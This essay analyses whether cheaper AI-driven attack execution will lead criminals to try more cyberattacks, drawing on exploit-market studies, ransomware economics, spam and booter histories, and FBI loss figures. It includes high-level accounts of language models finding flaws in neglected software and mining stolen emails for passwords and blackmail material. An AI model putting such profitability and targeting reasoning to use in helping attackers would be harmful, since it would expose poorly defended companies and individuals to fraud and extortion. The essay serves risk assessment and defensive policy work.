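To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records from the antivirus company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. Symantec's software recognises known attacks by their signatures, and the team matched these to the vulnerabilities the attacks targeted. They then paired each attack with a later one on a similar machine and checked whether the later attack targeted a different vulnerability. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's title are about 2.3 million observations of such pairs. The data contained 1,573 distinct signatures, and the team dropped 112 because each covered several vulnerabilities.

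Repeated attacks on the same vulnerability were the most common kind in every category of software. For around 800 days after an attack, a later attack was more likely to target the same vulnerability than a different one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent used the same exploit. This is strong evidence that mass attackers didn't rush to use everything available.

It is weaker evidence for the formula. If owners fixed 90 percent of vulnerable machines every six months, fewer than one of the original 200,000 in the example above would still be vulnerable after 1,000 days. Perhaps many owners never patch, in which case a single rate λ describes owners badly. Or attackers may keep sending old exploits to machines that are no longer vulnerable, since sending them takes almost no effort. Symantec's records count the attacks its software detected, including any that could not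 have worked.

The prediction of one exploit per version fit the data well for browser plug-ins. For office programs, attackers didn't move to a new vulnerability during the study, and the results for servers were unclear. The results for Internet Explorer contradicted the prediction, because attackers used a second exploit against the same version more often than the model predicts. One pair of flaws, published 98 days apart, accounted for this. They were so alike that the published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other.

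In the exception, mass attackers used a second exploit even though it reached no new machines. Allodi and colleagues argue that this fits their model because the second exploit cost almost nothing to make. Their explanation is reasonable, although they worked it out after seeing the result. The exception is also the part of the study most relevant to cheap execution, because attackers used a nearly free exploit that gave them no extra reach.

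The statistical model explains little of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The time between attacks and the features of the vulnerability account for less than 2 percent of it, and adding the user's location, habits and usual rate of attack raises this to 13 percent. Every effect has the predicted sign once the model controls for the type of user, but with more than two million observations, even tiny effects will be statistically significant.

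Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, and they have no time to write more. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because several sellers compete in the criminal markets, but they can't rule it out. Criminals might also struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. If the main shortage was skill, attackers left most attacks untried more because they couldn't carry them out than because they wanted to avoid the work.

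There is some direct evidence that price matters. Allodi spent more than six months building an identity in Russian hacking communities to regain access to a criminal market that had closed to outsiders. Standalone packages of exploits cost about $3,000 on average, while renting an exploit kit, a ready-made system for attacking many people, cost about $700 for three weeks. Exploits that were twice as expensive had roughly half the odds of mass use by attackers. This is a correlation from one market with 38 packages, and the data on mass use again came from Symantec.

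A more serious problem is that the Symantec data is old. The team collected it in July 2013, and attackers now seem much faster, at least in serious break-ins. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time to exploit a vulnerability at about minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically start before a patch exists. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

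These figures don't directly refute the model. They come from investigations into intrusions, including espionage, and the average excludes vulnerabilities that nobody exploited, so attackers could exploit a few flaws very quickly and still ignore the rest. But some of the attackers who exploited a recent flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software were criminals deploying ransomware, so the prediction that attackers will be slow looks doubtful for ransomware groups today.

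### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money, and Allodi and colleagues limit theirs to mass attackers. A spy service that wants one ministry's emails can't switch to an easier target, and it doesn't need to sell what it finds. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. A buyer who wants access for espionage doesn't need to steal enough money from the target to cover that price.

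States still have limited staff and time, so they presumably prefer an easy way in when one is available. But they don't necessarily use the easiest exploit, because some care more about staying hidden than about saving effort. Google Cloud describes espionage groups that target routers and other network equipment because these usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers.

Sabotage avoids two other obstacles, since a person with a grudge already knows whom to attack and doesn't need to collect any money. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several of his devices, even though the attack made no sense as a business. Honan thought himself lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley replies that they would probably have struggled to get any money out of it.

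The work-averse model can cover some of these people, since Allodi and colleagues let revenue include "kudos on hacker forums". A hacker who wants admiration may still reuse an old exploit if it impresses people enough. We can't test this with the Symantec data, because it doesn't show why anyone attacked.

Florêncio and Herley even suggested that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for money was good news, and that if the same hackers had wanted destruction, "we might be a great deal worse off". Banks have had centuries to learn how to deal with thieves, and getting away with money is much harder than breaking things.

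It is also harder to know what these attackers have left untried. Pesoli and colleagues note that public records undercount the most advanced attacks, partly because they often hit targets whose break-ins don't appear in ordinary incident data. Software makers also patch some of the flaws without publishing a full account of how attackers used them. Researchers can see from Symantec's data that mass attackers ignore thousands of vulnerabilities on ordinary computers, but nobody has comparable data for intelligence services.

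## Which limits on attackers does cheap execution remove?

An attacker with a cheap AI agent still has to find suitable victims, get money out of them and stay out of prison. Most of these count as costs in Herley's condition and the work-averse model, but AI doesn't reduce all costs equally. It has made exploits much cheaper to build, and has probably helped criminals least with collecting payment.

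### Small programs and neglected companies

Carlini and colleagues put the economics of an exploit in a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

They estimate that if an exploit costs $1,000, an attacker needs at least several thousand users to expect any profit. At the same profit per user, a $10 exploit would need only several dozen.

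To see whether models could already find flaws in little-used software, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions (small add-on programs), each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. In May 2025 they judged this too expensive for a real attacker, and the model couldn't test its own findings or produce working exploits. Agents can now do both in many cases, so that part of the result is out of date. The researchers also wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, and only one replied and fixed the problem. That finding probably still holds, so flaws in neglected software may stay open for a long time after someone finds them.

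Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make a similar argument about "trailing-edge organizations", companies that run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Such companies are common. A British government survey found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone think this neglect was close to rational. Most of these companies got away with it because an attack needed skilled people at many steps, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers. Many people with the right skills could also earn a comfortable living legally, in software jobs.

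If that is right, cheap execution exposes many companies at once, because their safety never depended on their defences. But Murphy and Stone infer the shortage of attackers largely from the number of vulnerable companies that nobody attacked. Many vulnerable companies would also go unattacked if plenty of people could break in but few could make money from it.

### Choosing victims when a wrong guess costs ten cents

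Herley's example, in which 1 target in 10,000 is viable, shows how the price of an attack affects which victims attackers choose. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose each success brings in $2,000.

- At $100 per attack, 1 attack in 20 must pay. The attacker needs a sign that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.
- At $1 per attack, 1 in 2,000 must pay, and the sign needs to be only 5 times as common. A positive mammogram, at 14.5 times, would be more than good enough.
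- At $0.10 per attack, the attacker needs no sign at all. An attack on a random target brings in 20 cents on average, which is twice what it costs.

In a population of a million, $100,000 pays for 1,000 attacks at the highest price, and the attacker breaks even only if 50 of them hit viable targets. At the lowest price, the same money pays for an attack on everyone, which reaches all 100 viable targets and brings in $200,000.

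Cheap attacks also make it cheap to find out whether an idea works. If 1 in 10,000 people is a viable target, someone who attacks 50,000 people at random has less than a 1 percent chance of missing every viable one. That trial costs $5 million at $100 per attack and $5,000 at 10 cents. A criminal could therefore afford to try ideas that turn out to be bad, and each would count as an attempt even though it never made money. This is perhaps the best economic argument that attackers will try far more of what they can imagine.

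But the supply of viable targets changes. According to a member of Golden Gate Institute's expert panel, when an attractive, cheap exploit appears, ransomware groups all use it immediately, scan the internet for vulnerable organisations, and have "used up" the victims within a couple of weeks. A lull then follows until the next exploit. In the illustration, if rival criminals and new patches halved the viable share, to 1 in 20,000, a random attack costing 10 cents would only break even. AI might shorten the lulls by producing exploits more often, but each gang would still compete with others that have the same tools.

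### A different attack for each victim

Attackers used to choose between attacking many people with little effort on each and attacking one person carefully, because each victim required human work. Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company, to test whether models could do some of that work.

A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords in the emails, and nearly a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5 percent wrong. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents and checking the results cost nothing.

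Finding a secret worth blackmailing someone over was much harder. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably work out from one man's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. Processing everyone's emails with it would have cost several thousand dollars, a lot for one usable secret. In another test, a model searched a million web images at about a cent each, and the researchers found 12 that contained real financial information, at a cost of more than $800 for each one found.

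These prices were already falling fast. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the emails and cost less than a hundredth as much. If the price of reading a person's whole correspondence fell by a similar factor, the Enron search would cost tens of dollars.

AI has also mostly removed the language barrier. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool did about as well in French or Russian as in English but found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The model's results varied by no more than about 6 percent across languages. A gang can now search victims' files even if none of its members can read the language.

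Tailoring raises the gain from each victim as well as lowering the cost. Someone with good backups may have no reason to pay to recover encrypted files but may pay to keep a secret, so more people become viable targets. If the viable share in the illustration doubled to 1 in 5,000, attacking everybody would be profitable at any cost below 40 cents per person.

### Collecting the money

The ten-cent attack is profitable only if collecting the $2,000 costs nothing. Suppose a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking whether each target has any money to take, and AI does everything else. Each attack now costs $20.10, so about 1 in 100 must pay, and the attacker again needs a sign about 100 times as common among viable targets as among other targets. Cutting the AI cost from ten cents to nothing would make almost no difference.

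A cost that arises only after an attack succeeds is less of an obstacle. If laundering uses up $1,500 of each $2,000, the attacker keeps $500, and a random attack earns 5 cents on average, or half its cost. To break even, the attacker needs a sign that is only twice as common among viable targets as among other targets, which shouldn't be hard to find. But if collecting the money costs $2,000 or more, the attack makes no profit even when execution is free.

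WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread by itself in 2017, shows how little an attack can earn when breaking in costs almost nothing. Murphy and Stone report that it infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but that victims paid only about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per computer. Investigators attributed it to North Korea, and its purpose is still unclear. Low earnings are not a reliable protection against such attacks, because the victims suffered these losses even though the attackers made little money.

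In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts whether AI could also help attackers collect ransoms. This was one of the steps the experts disagreed on most. Some thought AI could find more damaging files to threaten a company with, or write more persuasive messages for criminals who don't speak the victim's language well. Others replied that payment depends mainly on the company's policy, and that professional negotiators would outdo an AI. Only about 30 percent of ransomware victims pay, according to the figures Murray and colleagues used.

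Many ransomware gangs are "affiliates" of another group, as Stryzhak was of Nefilim, and some of the experts thought that getting accepted as an affiliate was harder than the technical work. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. A newcomer could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available. But victims have less reason to believe the threats and promises of a gang they have never heard of, and an AI agent can't give a new gang a reputation, at least not quickly.

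### Getting noticed

Carlini and colleagues don't think an attacker needs to worry much about a model's mistakes. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the attack loses only 10 percent of its value. But a failed attempt can alert the defender.

Golden Gate Institute gives the example of scam emails. If an employee reports one, the company can filter out the rest, so a criminal who can write a thousand emails for free may have no reason to send them all to the same company. He can send them to a thousand companies instead, as long as those companies don't share what they have seen.

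*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this mathematically. A defender protecting many systems has to divide its attention, which gives the attacker an advantage that grows with the number of systems. If a warning from one system fully improves detection on all the others, that advantage stops growing. Complicated attacks that touch many systems then become riskier, and attackers may go back to simple ones. Bono makes an exception for states seeking something very valuable, which would change their methods and keep attacking. Bono proves the main result for the systems of a single organisation, but extends it to many organisations only informally. That extension is rather pessimistic, because each organisation would benefit from shared warnings but has little incentive to pay for them.

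Detection matters most when the attacker is using a zero-day, because a defender who catches the attack may find the flaw and get it fixed. Zero-days have been difficult and expensive to find, so attackers have been reluctant to risk them on minor targets. AI should weaken this limit considerably, because an attacker who can replace a lost zero-day for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars has much less reason to save it. But defenders can also search more cheaply, and they may find and fix the same flaw before anyone has used it.

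Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when such a race puts an attacker off altogether. They have in mind AI systems such as assistants that read documents, but this part of their mathematics would apply to other software. The attacker gives up if

m · μ ≥ v · r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws before an attack, and μ is the rate at which it repairs the damage afterward. The attacker's gain per unit of time while the exploit works is v, r is how quickly the attacker's effort finds a flaw, and c is the cost of a unit of that effort.

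If c falls to a tenth of its value, the right side becomes ten times as large. A defender who was only just deterring the attacker would then lose the race for a given flaw 68 percent of the time. The defender could, for example, restore the deterrent by finding flaws twice as fast and repairing them five times as fast. So cheap attacks don't remove this limit permanently, but the defender has to keep improving to preserve it. The defender may also decide that full deterrence isn't worth paying for. In a version of the model with a fixed repair rate, if attacking becomes ten times cheaper, finding flaws must also become ten times cheaper before full deterrence is worthwhile. The model assumes that the attacker can see how good the defence is, which is often untrue, and an attacker won't be deterred by a defence they can't see.

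Companies do react to attacks, but often slowly. Murphy and Stone describe how Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, left an old system unpatched for months in 2017 and lost the records of about 148 million people. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching. Golden Gate Institute expects rapid change to generally favour attackers, because they can try a new tool on real targets straight away, while a company must first check that a new defence won't block its own customers. If attacks become more common, security will probably improve, but many companies may have to suffer an attack first.

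### Fear of being caught

Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken the fear of prosecution as well. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the hours they work or the code they reuse. An AI agent can run around the clock, write new code for each attack, and operate without being told who is giving it instructions. Murphy and Stone concede that investigators will eventually develop new methods.

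Their argument is stronger for sabotage than for theft, because disguising a break-in does nothing to disguise a payment.

Attackers may also hold back to avoid provoking a government. Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital. Murphy and Stone give two reasons to doubt that such restraint will continue. Restraint is harder to maintain among more attackers, since any one of them can break it. Attackers also can't predict how much damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause widespread disruption.

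Both replies seem right, although the second was just as true before AI. The first depends on who the new attackers are. Golden Gate Institute thinks the most important advances will include those that give sophisticated methods to people with few resources and little fear of the consequences. Governments have their own reasons for restraint, which one of the institute's panellists calls the "glass house" effect: every country is vulnerable, so none wants to attack first. Cheaper attacks don't make a country less vulnerable to retaliation.

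Cheap execution may hardly matter to the best state services. Another panellist says that they can already attack infrastructure successfully at little cost, and that they are limited by the intelligence they need about the target. They often have little time to act, and a failure can expose sources that took years to develop and that a cheaper exploit doesn't replace.

### Putting numbers on the increase

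Murray and colleagues tried to combine many of these limits into estimates. They built nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who tricks a company into paying a false invoice to a leading state's spies stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attack causes.

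The nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates while playing five kinds of security expert, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. The estimates cover attackers with the best AI of late 2025 and attackers with a future AI that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. Today's models are probably closer to that future AI.

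For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates and narrow them down to 10 gangs of about ten people that attack companies of the size and in the way the scenario covers. They estimate that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year without AI, based partly on how long the work takes. An average attempt takes one person four or five days, so a gang with six people on the job could in theory make six attempts a week. The team halved this to allow for disorganisation, which gives about 150 a year, then raised the estimate to 200 because historical records suggested about 350.

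They also concluded that the price of tools and services wouldn't limit the number of attempts. Their other figures support this. About 6.4 percent of attempts succeed technically, and a success brings in $165,000 on average after allowing for victims who don't pay, so an attempt is worth about $10,600. The labour for an attempt costs only about $500 at the $30,000 salary they assume for a Russian specialist. With that margin, gangs should have been hiring as fast as they could. Either the estimates are too generous, or something else held the gangs back, such as caution or a lack of people they could trust. If they lacked people, an AI agent that saved time could lead to many more attacks even if it saved no money.

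| Ransomware against small and medium-sized companies | Gangs | Attempts per gang per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| With the best AI of late 2025 | 12 | 215 | about 2,600 |
| With AI that solves both benchmarks | 18 | 250 | about 4,500 |

The numbers of gangs and attempts in the table are Murray and colleagues' most likely values, and each total is the product of the two. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts, whose estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts' estimates. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total harm. With the AI of 2025, the simulated experts' range for the number of gangs runs from about 4 to 58, so we can conclude very little from the rise from 10 to 12 alone.

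Across the nine scenarios, the number of attacks generally rises with AI, most of all for amateur invoice fraud and data theft with bought passwords. The number of gangs attacking large companies hardly changes. The number of attempts per attacker is not the main source of change in any scenario. The simulated experts' reasons included the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure, while the human experts wondered whether gangs would want that much attention.

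In the espionage scenario, the AI of 2025 leads to fewer attacks. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the simulated experts thought AI tools of that time would get in the way of highly skilled spies and sometimes mislead them. The other is a statistical accident. The estimates without AI had long tails, and the simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowers the average. For example, under the team's formula for quantities, an estimate with a most likely value of 10 has an average of 23.5 if the range is 1 to 100, but 10 if the range is 5 to 15, so the average falls by more than half even though the most likely value is the same. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI makes spies attack less.

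The estimates could be too high because they leave out any reaction by defenders. They also assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards. The choice of scenarios matters more for the claim that every imagined attack will be tried. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that were already common. They explain that their method, which estimates changes from a known starting point, doesn't work well for an attack nobody makes today, because such an attack starts with zero attackers and zero attempts. They add that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. Their figures give some support to the weak version of the claim, that familiar attacks will become more frequent, but can't be used to estimate how many untried ideas attackers will take up.

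## What happened when earlier kinds of attack became cheap?

Several kinds of attack became much cheaper before AI agents existed. If execution cost is the main thing limiting attackers, each fall in price should have led to a surge in attempts, so these cases are a rough test of the claim. The test is biased in the claim's favour because researchers mostly study cheap attacks that became popular, and an attack that became cheap but was never used would have left little to study.

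### Spam

In 2008 computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam for the criminals who controlled it. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to a harmless copy of the spammers' website. Over 26 days Storm sent almost 350 million of the altered emails advertising an online pharmacy, and 28 people tried to buy something.

That is one customer for every 12 million emails. The orders came to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. People who sent spam for hire charged roughly $80 per million, so a pharmacy that hired one would have lost about nine-tenths of what it paid. The researchers suspected the campaign was profitable only because Storm's operators sent the spam for themselves. They estimated the whole network could bring in about $3.5 million a year, but that figure depends on 28 orders and a guess that they had seen 1.5 percent of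 the network.

The going rate was less than a hundredth of a cent per email. That is close to the zero cost Herley assumed for spam, but paying it would still have made this campaign a bad investment.

Low prices produced an enormous number of spam emails, but a few large senders seem to have dominated the business. When one big spammer went down in 2009, the world's email traffic fell by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Filters also limited spam, because email providers blocked most of it before it reached even the junk folder. Of the computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on a single blacklist.

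Spam still did a lot of damage. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Americans lost about $100 for every dollar that spammers and merchants took in worldwide.

### Denial of service for a few dollars

Denial-of-service attacks flood a website or an internet connection with traffic. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with almost no technical skill. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited use (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*). Police believe many customers are minors. Some use booters to disconnect opponents from online games, and others to disrupt exams at school.

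This closely matches Schneier's worry about ability without skill. The customer usually just wants to annoy somebody, so having to make money from the attack isn't an obstacle either.

SecurityWeek (2017) describes a study that counted 20.9 million denial-of-service attacks in two years, or about 28,700 a day, which was a thousand times more than other reports had indicated. Counts vary widely by source. In late 2022, two networks of decoy servers recorded about 45,000 and 80,000 attacks a week. Customers of one security company reported about 400,000 a week, and booters, the services that sell these attacks, claimed 55 million.

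Most of the attacks are weak. They typically last five to ten minutes and often can't shut down a major site. The study that SecurityWeek describes found that site owners largely ignored the low-level attacks. Most booters earn very little, although a few have made hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Police have repeatedly tried to close the market. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. Vu and colleagues cite research that found fewer attacks for a few weeks afterwards, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found no significant change in the number of attacks or in the traffic that hit victims.

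A larger operation in December 2022 took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day. The new sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, and attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent. Some of that fall may have been the usual lull around Christmas, and the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them returned and the number of attacks barely changed.

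A much cheaper measure may have worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but it suggests that fear of the law kept some people from launching an attack they could easily afford.

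The number of customers is also small compared with the number of people who could afford to attack someone. Billions of people use the internet, and many of them must have a grudge and $20 to spend on an attack. Before the 2022 operation, the seized sites together had an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and each visitor came about twice.

### Ready-made kits and published exploits

A kit is a skilled criminal's work packaged for other people to use. Allodi, for example, studied a Russian market where exploit kits were for rent. A phishing kit might contain copies of a bank's login page. Vu and colleagues write that each stage in this industrialisation of crime "drastically reduced the skill and cost barriers".

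Kits let more people carry out attacks, but buyers mostly repeat what the seller has already worked out. Ransomware affiliates like Stryzhak, for example, use another group's code. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 63 new ransomware variants in 2025. Yet ten variants accounted for 56.8 percent of the reported ransomware incidents. A new variant may also be little more than an old program with a new name.

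The number of ransomware complaints to the FBI has fluctuated from year to year but hasn't surged. It was 2,474 in the *2020 Internet Crime Report* and 3,611 five years later, a rise of 46 percent. Many victims never file a complaint, so the real numbers are higher and the trend is uncertain.

Publishing a working exploit should be an even better test of the claim, because it immediately saves everyone else almost all the work of building it. A serious attack can follow within weeks. WannaCry spread with the help of a Windows exploit that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a month earlier. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many computers didn't have it.

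WannaCry is famous because it did so much damage, so we can't use it to estimate how often attackers use published exploits. For that, we would also have to count the published exploits that nobody used. Even then, a simple comparison between flaws with and without published exploits would be misleading, because researchers probably prefer to write exploits for popular software, which attackers would favour anyway.

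### Why the flood didn't come

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many people predicted that rapid growth in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities would bring rapid growth in attacks. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, replied that we have already tested this kind of reasoning. People had made three similar predictions:

- convincing AI text would cause a tsunami of attacks that rely on deception;
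- convincing AI voices would cause a surge in phone scams;
- deepfakes, or realistic fake video and audio, would cause a deluge of misinformation.

All three abilities are now nearly free and take no special skill to use. Saxe agrees that criminals use them, but he thinks we have seen much less of this than the alarming predictions suggested. He also says that using a new exploit against a real target takes considerably more skill and infrastructure than expanding a phishing business with AI. If attackers were slow to adopt the easier tools, we should expect them to adopt new exploits even more slowly.

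Saxe's explanation is that attacks come from attackers' goals, not from technology, and that attackers pursue those goals in the easiest way their circumstances allow. Most can already get what they want with simple phishing, stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities, so a shortage of new exploits isn't holding them back. He would therefore start by asking which goals attackers couldn't achieve before, which groups the new models would help, and what habits or organisational problems would slow those groups down.

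This argument applies the idea of the work-averse attacker to AI tools instead of exploits. I find it convincing about established criminals, but it has three weaknesses. Saxe writes about "today's attacker constituencies", while Schneier is concerned about people who aren't attackers yet because they lack the skill. The comparison with phishing is also weaker now that agents do some of the difficult work of using an exploit. Finally, Saxe accepts that attackers' use of AI may be on a "slow rising exponential", in which case the flood of attacks may just be delayed.

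### Five times the losses

One of Saxe's readers replied that the flood of attacks did come. Losses in the FBI's complaint data rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which the reader described as a fairly consistent increase of 20 to 30 percent a year.

Both totals are correct, but losses didn't grow steadily. They rose by about 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, then by 21, 33 and 26 percent in the next three years. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the fastest growth came before most people had access to convincing AI text. In dollars, the average annual increase was slightly larger after 2022, at about $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion before. Neither comparison looks like a sudden change caused by AI.

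In 2025 the FBI also reported 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 percent of the total. Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 | Losses in 2025 complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $4.2 billion | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Investment fraud | $336 million | $8.6 billion | $632 million |
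| Business email compromise | $1.9 billion | $3.0 billion | $30 million |
| Tech support fraud | $146 million | $2.1 billion | $19 million |
| Romance and similar fraud | $600 million | $929 million | $19 million |
| Ransomware | $29 million | $32 million | $0 |

(In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account to get someone to send a payment.)

If AI caused all the losses in the last column and none in 2020, it would account for about 5 percent of the five-year rise. The true share could be higher, because many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI. It could also be lower, because the FBI labels any complaint that refers to AI. That presumably includes fake investments in AI companies, and many of the labelled scams would have happened without AI. The FBI has no comparable figures for earlier years, so the data can't show whether AI's share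 is growing.

Cryptocurrency is much more closely connected with the rise. Complaints that mention it accounted for $246 million of losses in 2020 and $11.4 billion in 2025, an increase equal to two-thirds of the total rise. A mention doesn't prove that cryptocurrency caused the loss, and some of these complaints also mention AI. But cryptocurrency lets scammers do without money mules, as it did for ransomware gangs. Being able to collect money more easily may explain more of the growth in losses than scams becoming cheaper to carry out.

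Cryptocurrency investment fraud was the largest source of losses, at $7.2 billion. The scammers typically win a victim's trust through long conversations and then direct the victim's money to a fake trading platform. The FBI attributes most of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These organisations use AI to help with the conversations, but it evidently hadn't replaced their human workers by 2025.

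Reported losses from the voice scams in Saxe's list are small. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related "distress" scams, in which a criminal may clone the voice of a relative who supposedly needs help. Of these cases, this comes closest to an attack that is cheap, widely known and rarely tried, although some victims surely never report the scam and others never discover that the voice was fake. This data can't be used to test his third example, misinformation.

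The reader and Saxe are also measuring different things, losses and the number of attacks. Complaints to the FBI rose by only 27 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint went from about $5,300 to $20,699. Complaints aren't a count of attempts, since most people who ignore a scam email don't report it. Still, most of the rise in losses came from larger losses per complaint. Saxe can be right that there was no flood of attacks even though total losses grew fivefold.

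### Volume, variety and harm

The volume of phishing and the harm it causes can move in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI fell by 36 percent, from 298,878 to 191,561, while reported losses rose more than elevenfold, from $18.7 million to $215.8 million.

Denial of service shows the opposite pattern. People launch millions of these attacks a year, but the FBI received only 2,018 complaints about them in 2020, with total losses of $512,127, or about $254 each. These figures miss most of the harm, including the ruined exams and games. Still, they suggest that many cheap attacks could all be tried without much financial damage, while a modest rise in more profitable attacks could cause large losses.

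Earlier falls in price are decent evidence about how many attacks to expect from AI, but much weaker evidence about how many different ideas attackers will try. Spam, booters and kits each made a particular kind of attack cheap, and attackers then repeated it against more targets. A booter's customer can choose the victim but is limited to the attacks the booter sells, whereas an AI agent's user can describe a new idea and have the agent try it.

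## Have attackers tried more since AI agents could hack?

By late 2025, agents could run much of an intrusion on their own. If the effort of carrying out attacks was what held attackers back, they should have attempted many more since then. They probably have, but the evidence is indirect because hardly anyone can count attempts.

### What leaves a record

A failed attack usually leaves a few lines in a log that nobody reads. The target may never notice, and a company that does has little reason to tell anyone. Official figures are vague too: GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by auditors who work for the US Congress, says only that attacks on government and private systems happen "thousands of times each day".

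Researchers therefore count things that do leave a record:

- Scans are automatic checks of which machines on the internet run a particular program. Decoy machines can log them, but a scan may come from a researcher as easily as from a criminal.
- Exploited vulnerabilities are flaws that somebody has seen attackers use. Each counts once, whether attackers used it on one machine or a million.
- Intrusions are successful break-ins, and the count includes only those that someone discovered.
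- Reported losses, like the FBI's, leave out attacks that failed.

Any of these can rise because people are looking harder. For example, the number of known exploited flaws rose sharply from 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links this to three security companies that began registering far more flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for a popular website-building program. Attackers may have been using such flaws all along.

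Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws and runs vulnerable machines as decoys. In the first half of 2026, researchers learned of 495 flaws that attackers had started to use. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on only 61 of them, and the US government's list of exploited flaws included only 12 of those 61.

Unlike other observers, AI companies can check what attackers ask their models to do, even when the attacks fail. But each company sees only how its own models are used, and nobody sees what a criminal does with an open-weight model on a private machine.

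### Twice as many flaws

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue has a numbered entry for each publicly recorded vulnerability. Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 48,196 new entries in 2025. On 18 November 2026, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's total had already passed 100,000. The French site Clubic, citing VulnCheck, wrote the same month that AI explained most of the increase. It also reported that about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities had evidence of use in real attacks (the exploited share).

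A steady share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, there would have been about 675 in 2025 and 1,400 by mid-November 2026.

VulnCheck's own counts don't show a doubling, at least up to June 2026, because the share of recorded flaws that were exploited fell. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, about 1.8 percent of the flaws recorded that year (VulnCheck, 2026). *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives a share of 1.9 percent for the first half of 2025 and 1.4 percent for the first half of 2026. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws grew by 10 percent while recorded flaws grew by 45 percent.

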